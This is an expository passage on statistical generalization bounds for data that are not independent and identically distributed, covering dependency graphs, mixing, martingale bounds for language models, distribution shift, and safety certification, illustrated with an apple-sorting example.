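The detector can also tell old photographs from new ones almost perfectly when old and new crates come from the same distribution. If every crate has a visible serial number, the detector can memorize which crates are old and which are new, and then recognize other photographs of the same crates. To test for a shift, the packer must therefore keep all photographs of a crate in the same half of the detector's data, either training or test.

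### From a detected change to a rise in error

A rejection by any of these tests is evidence that the data are not i.i.d., but it does not show that the classifier's error has risen. For example, the date-printing camera would make a detector perfect even if the classifier's error stayed the same. The MNIST result is surprising because the dataset's makers reportedly shuffled it. They may not have shuffled it completely, but that would not make the digits harder to read.

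To connect a change with the rise in error, the packer has to look at the mistakes. If russets made up 200 of the 2,000 new apples and 80 of the 170 mistakes, the error on the other apples would still be 5%, so the russets would account for the whole rise.

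## Which error guarantees remain when the data are not i.i.d.?

If the photographs depend on each other, or the apples have changed, the proof of the 6.2% bound no longer applies. The packer can use other bounds that replace the i.i.d. assumption with a different one, but most are either looser or apply to a different error from the one the packer cares about.

### Dependence with a known structure

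People often know which examples may depend on each other but not how strongly. A dependency graph records this knowledge with a point for each example and a line between any two that may be dependent. If no line joins two separate sets of points, the examples in one set must be independent of those in the other. For the packer's 10,000 test photographs, a line connects every pair from the same crate.

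Now colour the points so that no line connects two of the same colour. The chromatic number χ is the smallest number of colours that suffices. It is 50 here, since the 50 photographs from one crate all need different colours. Svante Janson extended Hoeffding's inequality to such graphs in 2004, and Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, survey the bounds that followed. For a fixed classifier, Janson's result implies that with probability at least 1 − δ,

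true error ≤ measured error + √( χ ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

This is Hoeffding's formula with n/χ in place of n. The packer's 10,000 photographs count as 200, and the slack is again 8.7 points. The proof sorts the dependent examples into independent sets:

1. Each colour contains one photograph from each of the 200 crates, and these 200 are independent.
2. The measured error is the average of the 50 error rates for the separate colours. Because the exponential function is convex, the exponential of this average is at most the average of the 50 exponentials.
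3. Each of those exponentials has the expected value that 200 independent examples would give, so the rest of Hoeffding's proof works with n = 200.

(Janson's theorem uses the fractional chromatic number, which lets an example split its weight between colours and is sometimes smaller.)

A graph can also describe overlapping groups. Suppose 50 people labelled the photographs, each labelling one apple from every crate. If some labellers are careless, lines must also connect all 200 photographs that each person labelled. Then χ rises to 200, the effective size falls to 50, and the slack doubles to 17 points.

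The graph bound doesn't require an estimate of the correlation, but it reduces the effective sample size by the same amount whether the dependence is weak or strong. At a correlation of 0.02 within crates, the variance formula gives an effective size of 5,051, while the graph bound still uses 200.

Finding χ is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large graph. *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (2009) points out that the fractional version is known exactly in some useful cases. In ranking, for example, a program might learn from comparisons between pairs of apples. With 100 apples there are 4,950 pairs, and two pairs are dependent if they share an apple. The pairs can be split into 99 sets of 50 so that no two pairs in the same set share an apple. The bound therefore counts the 4,950 pairs as 50 independent examples.

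For other graphs, χ is at most one more than the largest number of lines at any point. Suppose each photograph on a conveyor belt may depend on the four before it and the four after it. Each point then has at most eight lines, so χ is at most nine, which gives a slack of 3.7 points. But five colours used in rotation are enough, and they reduce the slack to 2.7 points.

The same replacement of n works for trained classifiers, but it loosens their bounds more. For the packer's 1,000-bit classifier, with its training error of 3%, the sharper Occam bound was 7.3% for 40,000 independent photographs. If the photographs come from 800 crates, the bound is 64%. Stability bounds need an inequality that covers more general quantities than averages, which reduces the effective number of examples further. When each example depends only on its neighbours in a chain, χ is 2, so the effective number for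 an average is half the actual number. With the general inequality that Zhang and Amini give for chains and trees, it is about a quarter.

### Dependence that fades with distance

In a long sequence, every example may depend a little on every other. Every pair of points in the graph is then connected, so χ equals n and the bound is useless. Mixing bounds instead assume that events become nearly independent as the time between them grows, which is how *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition* (2019) describes mixing. The coefficient β(a) measures the dependence that remains after a gap of a steps. It is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of past and future and the joint distribution they would have if independent.

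Bin Yu's blocking argument of 1994 turns this coefficient into a bound for stationary sequences, whose distribution does not change over time:

1. Cut the n examples into 2μ blocks of a consecutive examples each, so that n = 2aμ.
2. Take every other block. These μ blocks have gaps of a steps between them, so treating them as independent changes any probability by at most (μ − 1)β(a).
3. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to the μ block averages.
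4. Do the same with the remaining blocks, and add up the failure probabilities.

For a fixed classifier, the slack is

√( ln(2/δ′) / (2μ) ), where δ′ = δ − 2(μ − 1)β(a).

Suppose β(a) is e^(−a/5) for the packer's 10,000 photographs. Blocks of 50 then give μ = 100 and a slack of 13.9 points at δ = 0.05. If the correlation between mistakes faded at the same rate, the variance formula would give an effective size of about 1,000, so the blocks waste much of the information in the data. Shorter blocks do not help, and with blocks of 40, δ′ is negative, so there is no bound.

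Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008) extended stability bounds to stationary mixing sequences in *Stability Bound for Stationary Phi-mixing and Beta-mixing Processes*. They later proved a bound for classifiers chosen from a large set. *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023) restates this later bound and criticizes it because its slack and its term for the set's complexity both depend on μ instead of n.

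The bigger difficulty is that hardly anyone knows β(a). If dependence in the example faded half as fast, as e^(−a/10), blocks of 50 would give no guarantee, and blocks of 100 would give a slack of 19 points. Estimating β(a) is harder than estimating a correlation because β(a) covers every event that could link the past with the future, which means comparing the distributions of whole stretches of data. A single sequence contains few stretches that are far enough apart to count as separate examples. It also contains no evidence about patterns longer than itself, so photographs from one harvest can't show how much one harvest resembles the next.

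*Rademacher complexity of stationary sequences* (2011) mentions estimators for mixing coefficients but notes that nobody had derived bounds that use the estimates in place of the true values. *Mixture of Online and Offline Experts for Non-stationary Time Series* (2022) calls the mixing assumption hard to verify in practice. Zhang and Amini prefer graphs because it is often much easier to tell whether two examples are dependent than how strongly. *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies* (2024) combines the two approaches by letting dependence fade with distance in a graph, but this again requires knowing how fast it fades.

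### Martingale bounds and language models

Martingale bounds need no dependency graph or mixing rate. They compare each outcome with its expected value given everything that came before. The differences tend to cancel even when the examples are strongly dependent, because each expected value already accounts for what can be predicted from earlier examples. Azuma's inequality then gives a fixed classifier the same slack as Hoeffding's, which is 1.2 percentage points for the packer's 10,000 photographs.

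However, the bound now limits the average of those conditional expected values rather than the true error. Suppose the classifier gets each crate entirely right or entirely wrong, with a true error of 8% but a measured error of 5%. The first apple from a crate then determines the outcomes for the other 49. The average conditional error is therefore about 5.1%, which is below the bound of 6.2%, but the classifier will err on 8% of apples from new crates.

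This trade has made bounds computable for large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so earlier bounds counted whole documents as the examples. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Non-vacuous bounds therefore required compressing the models so severely that they no longer worked well.

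*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang et al., 2024) combines Azuma's inequality with the Occam bound. The slack for the error rate has the same formula as before, with the number of tokens as n. For LLaMA2 models stored at about two bits per parameter and a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, the bound on the share of wrong next-token predictions was 47.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 58.3% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model fits the text better, but its 140 billion bits give a slack of about 20 points, compared with 6 for the smaller model.

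The guarantee covers new next tokens only when they follow contexts already in the data. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that the quantity is still informative because many contexts have several plausible continuations. They estimated it for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. This supports their argument only modestly, because almost any measure of quality improves with size within one model family. The restriction matters less in antibody design, another of their applications, where biologists start from known sequences and propose changes. Their bound on the error rate for predicting the next amino acid was as low as 19.4%.

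Finzi and colleagues tightened the bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. In their typical case, the slack is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is a unit of loss based on natural logarithms), compared with a training loss of about 2 nats and a random-guessing loss of about 11. They predict that the slack will shrink as developers enlarge models and datasets together, because larger models have less variable losses and compression degrades them less. These bounds apply to the same quantity as in the earlier work, so they do not cover new contexts either.

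*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) does cover new sequences, but brings back mixing. For N independent sequences of T tokens, it limits the expected gap between training loss and loss on new sequences to

K √( τ I / (2NT) ).

Here τ measures how slowly dependence fades, I is the information the trained model contains about its training data, and K grows with the length of the context. Neither τ nor I can be determined from a single training run. The result also bounds only the average gap over training sets, not the gap of a particular trained model.

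### Shifts of known form or limited size

A bound can survive a shift if somebody knows how the distribution changed. Importance weighting multiplies each mistake by w, the probability of such an example under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. The average of the weighted mistakes then has the new true error as its expected value. If no weight exceeds W, Hoeffding's inequality gives

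new true error ≤ weighted measured error + W √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

In the earlier example, rough roads raised the share of bruised apples from 10% to 30% and the true error from 5% to 9%. Bruised apples now get a weight of 3 and sound ones a weight of 7/9. The weighted error on the old photographs is then about 9%, the slack is three times 1.2 points, and the bound is 12.7%.

If the packer knows only that the shift is limited, a distributionally robust bound can be used, which holds for every distribution within a chosen distance, the radius, of the old one. The result depends on how distance is measured. For total variation, the radius is added to the i.i.d. bound. For the KL divergence, the new true error q satisfies kl(q‖p) ≤ radius, where p is the old true error. The table compares these options for the rough roads, with each radius just large enough to include the new distribution.

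| Method | What the packer must know | Bound (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Hoeffding bound | that nothing has changed | 6.2 |
| Importance weighting | the new share of bruised apples | 12.7 |
| KL ball | that the divergence is at most 0.154 | 23.3 |
| Total variation ball | that the distance is at most 20 points | 26.2 |

The bound is higher when the packer knows less, and the old photographs alone provide none of this knowledge. Estimating the weights or the radius from a few new photographs, without allowing for error in the estimate, gives an estimated bound rather than a guaranteed one.

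Importance weighting also fails if the old data contain too few examples of the new kind. The russets never appeared in the old photographs, so no weight can represent them, and the KL divergence is infinite. If russets had made up 0.1% of the old apples and then risen to 10%, their weight would be 100 and the slack would be 122 percentage points. A total variation ball with a radius of 10 percentage points still works, and gives a bound of 16.2% for a true error of 8.5%.

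Minimax risk classifiers use a narrower kind of uncertainty set, defined by the expected values of a set of features. A shift therefore affects their guarantee only as far as it changes those values, provided that the term φ(μ) also accounts for the new inputs. If a feature's expected value drifts by more than its allowance λ, the excess adds to the bound in proportion to the feature's coefficient, as sampling error does. Versions for drifting tasks therefore track these expected values over time.

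Using a longer record reduces sampling error but includes older data. Suppose that a feature between −1 and 1 drifts by at most 0.01 a week, and the packer takes 500 photographs a week. If we average the last three weeks, the drift plus one standard error is at most about 0.046. This limit rises to 0.055 with one week, because the sample is smaller, and to 0.078 with twelve weeks, because the data are older. The maximum drift of 0.01 a week is again an assumption about the future.

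### The domain-adaptation bound

Total variation is a harsh measure because it counts changes that no classifier of the kind in use would notice. Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a more selective bound in 2010. For every classifier in a set H,

new true error ≤ old true error + d/2 + λ.

An i.i.d. bound can limit the true error on the old distribution. Two classifiers in H may disagree more or less often on the new distribution than on the old one, and the divergence d is twice the largest such change for any pair. Counting disagreements doesn't require the correct labels, so unlabelled photographs are enough to estimate d. For the date-printing camera, d is zero if every classifier in H ignores the corner.

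The last term, λ, is the joint error, which is the lowest sum of true errors on the old and new distributions that any single classifier in H achieves. (It is unrelated to the allowance λ above.) If one classifier does well on both distributions, λ is small. Checking this requires labels for the new data, which are usually missing.

The supermarket's stricter rule changes the correct label for 4% of apples, but the apples look the same as before. So d is zero, and no number of unlabelled photographs would reveal a problem. Any classifier gets those 4% wrong under one rule or the other, so λ is at least 4 points and the bound is at least 9%, which is the new true error. A packer who assumed that λ was zero would still calculate a bound of 5%, which is below the true error.

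De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, compared a version of this bound with actual errors. They trained a simple linear classifier on a mixture of examples from the distribution of interest and a shifted one. Adding a few shifted examples lowered the error, but adding many raised it. The bound often did not follow this pattern, and it was vacuous in every case they plotted.

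Two terms in the formulas appear to make the bound this high. The first is sampling error, which adds 165 points with 100 examples of each kind and δ = 0.05. More data would shrink that term but not the second, the joint error, which is the sum of one classifier's error rates on the two distributions. In the main example, the classes overlap so much that the best possible classifier errs 31% of the time, so the joint error is at least about 62%. With unlimited data in equal parts and a shift of 1.6 units, the bound would still be at least 93%, although the classifier's actual error would be about 31%. The bound is therefore more promising for tasks that some classifier in H can do almost perfectly.

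### Bounds without probability

Some researchers leave probability out of the bound and add it only at the end, if at all. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, start from the form

error on new data ≤ error on old data + dissimilarity between the two datasets.

Both datasets are finite and fixed, so there is no δ. One of their results concerns a model that fits the old data exactly and is the simplest that does so, where a norm ‖f‖ measures complexity. If R limits the size of the inputs, the average squared error on the new data is at most

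R² (‖f_both‖² − ‖f_old‖²),

where f_both is the simplest model that fits both datasets. New data that resemble the old should require little extra complexity. But nobody can calculate ‖f_both‖ without the new labels, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly.

Using the inequality to predict error on new examples requires further assumptions. If the examples are i.i.d. and some function fits them all, the increases in ‖f‖² as examples are added one at a time sum to at most that function's squared norm. The average increase over n steps is therefore at most 1/n of that squared norm, and the expected error on the next example shrinks accordingly.

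A second result needs no new data. A support vector machine that separates two classes without mistakes has a leave-one-out error of at most R²‖f‖²/n. This error is the fraction of examples that are misclassified when each is removed in turn and the machine is retrained on the rest. If all inputs lie within 1 of the origin and the boundary is at least 0.1 from each, the bound is 100/n, or 5% for 2,000 photographs.

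That statement is true of any such dataset, including one full of copies. If each photograph is copied 50 times, the boundary stays where it is, n rises to 100,000 and the limit falls to 0.1%. The leave-one-out error really is that low, because 49 copies of each removed photograph remain. The limit applies to new photographs only if we assume that they relate to the old ones as the old ones relate to each other. Raginsky and Recht assume i.i.d. data at this point, although exchangeability would be enough.

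Kawaguchi, Bengio and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization in Machine Learning via Analytical Learning Theory*, had earlier bounded the gap between a model's expected loss and its average loss on a dataset by the product of two quantities, the variation and the discrepancy. The variation measures how much the model's loss changes across the space of examples. The discrepancy is the largest difference, over a family of boxes in that space, between the share of the dataset in a box and the true probability of the box. The bound makes no statistical assumptions, so it holds for any dataset, however it was produced. But the discrepancy depends on the unknown distribution, and Kawaguchi and colleagues need the i.i.d. assumption to show that it is small.

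*Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (Gottschling, Gawlikowski and Caprio, 2026) has a similar name but bounds the lowest error any classifier could achieve when the same input may have several correct labels. The user chooses a measure of distance between inputs and decides how much noise is plausible. The method then builds an enlarged dataset in which each input comes with all the labels that the noise allows, and calculates K, the average disagreement among them. The lowest possible error on this enlarged dataset lies between K/2 and K. If K is 8%, no classifier can get below 4% error on that dataset. This result does not limit how high a given classifier's error can be, so it cannot replace the packer's bound.

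### Can anyone verify that data are i.i.d.?

Raginsky and Recht avoid the i.i.d. assumption because they think nobody can verify it, even in principle. Unlike a sample size or the difference between two error rates, which anyone can check, the "fixed but unknown probability distribution" is a theoretical construct that nobody observes, and no finite dataset can establish that it exists. They also object to the label "out-of-distribution". People blame a change of distribution when a model does badly on new data and credit the model with adapting to one when it does well, so the change doesn't explain either result.

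Defenders of the i.i.d. assumption can reply that data can at least show it to be false, as the USPS digits did, although some violations cannot be detected from the data. They can also point out that deterministic bounds do not remove the uncertainty, because before next month's apples arrive, their dissimilarity to the old ones is as unknown as their distribution. Raginsky and Recht accept that any claim about new data requires some assumption about how they relate to the old. Their approach makes it easier to see where that assumption enters, but an i.i.d. bound at least gives the packer a number in advance.

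People can sometimes make the i.i.d. assumption true. If an apple packer lists all the crates in a warehouse and picks some with a random number generator, the probability in the bound comes from the generator. The bound then doesn't depend on nature drawing apples from a distribution, and an auditor can check how the packer made the draw. The guarantee covers only the crates on the list, as with Höltgen and Williamson's finite populations.

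### A fresh sample from the place of use

Such a draw gives the packer the most dependable replacement for the old bound. It requires new labels, but no graph, mixing rate or limit on the shift:

1. List the crates that the classifier will sort in the coming month.
2. Pick some at random. If crates differ in size, give larger ones a proportionally higher chance, so that the average over crates matches the average over apples.
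3. Label the same number of randomly chosen apples from each selected crate.
4. Calculate the classifier's error rate for each crate, and apply a test-set bound with the number of crates as n.

The crates may contain russets, travel over rough roads or fall under a new rule about marks. These changes all affect the sample and the rest of the month's apples in the same way. The table shows the resulting bounds at δ = 0.05 for a measured error of 5%.

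| Sample | Formula | Bound (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 apples from each of 200 crates | Hoeffding, square-root form | 13.7 |
| 50 apples from each of 200 crates | Hoeffding, kl form | 9.7 |
| 1 apple from each of 200 crates | exact binomial | 8.4 |
| 1 apple from each of 10,000 crates | exact binomial | 5.4 |

The exact formula requires each outcome to be 0 or 1, so it works for single apples but not for crate averages. At the same measured error, one apple from each of 200 crates therefore gives a smaller error bound than 10,000 apples from the same crates. Labeling more apples per crate makes the measured error vary less between samples, but if the packer can label 10,000 apples, it is far better to spread them over as many crates as possible.

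The bound holds only if the packer does not use this sample to choose or retrain the classifier, and it covers only the crates on the list. The packer can get a bound for each month's crates by drawing a new sample every month. For a 95% guarantee that all twelve bounds in a year hold, each needs δ = 0.05/12, which raises the square-root slack for 1,000 crates from 3.9 percentage points to 5.2.

### What certification of safety-critical systems requires

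Aircraft, trains and cars need much lower error rates than apple sorting. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by a group that includes engineers from Airbus, Renault and the French railways, describes how safety engineers set a maximum failure rate for each system, with lower limits for failures that have worse consequences. For failures that could destroy an airliner, the usual target is one per billion flight hours.

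A test-set bound cannot establish such a rate. Even with no failures, the exact bound at δ = 0.05 falls to one in a billion only after three billion independent hours, or about 340,000 years of flight for one aircraft. Recording more images per hour does not help much, since successive images from one landing are nearly identical. Bounds from training data cannot fill the gap because they are too loose for deep networks, as Delseny and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that the i.i.d. assumption may fail, and that careless use of probabilities can be very misleading for rare events.

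According to Delseny and colleagues, existing software standards address systematic errors, which have a definite cause that engineers can remove from the design. A trained classifier also makes statistical errors, which depend on the sample it learned from, and the standards do not cover these. Delseny and colleagues therefore call for new standards that cover both kinds.

When safety engineers cannot measure a rate, they make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, restrict the analysis to foreseeable conditions, and revise it after accidents. Restricting the conditions also helps with a generalization bound, because it defines the population that a test sample should represent. If a landing system may operate only at listed airports in daylight, its makers can test it on a random sample of daylight landings at those airports. The bound then holds only while pilots keep to those conditions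 and the conditions do not change.

Engineers also calculate the rates of rare failures from the failure rates of individual components, using assumptions about how failures spread. Suppose that two classifiers each miss one obstacle in 10,000, and the system fails only if both miss the same one. If their mistakes are independent, the system fails once in 100 million obstacles. But two classifiers trained on similar images tend to fail in the same conditions, such as fog. If the second classifier also misses just 1% of the obstacles that the first one misses, the system fails once in a million obstacles, which is 100 times as often.
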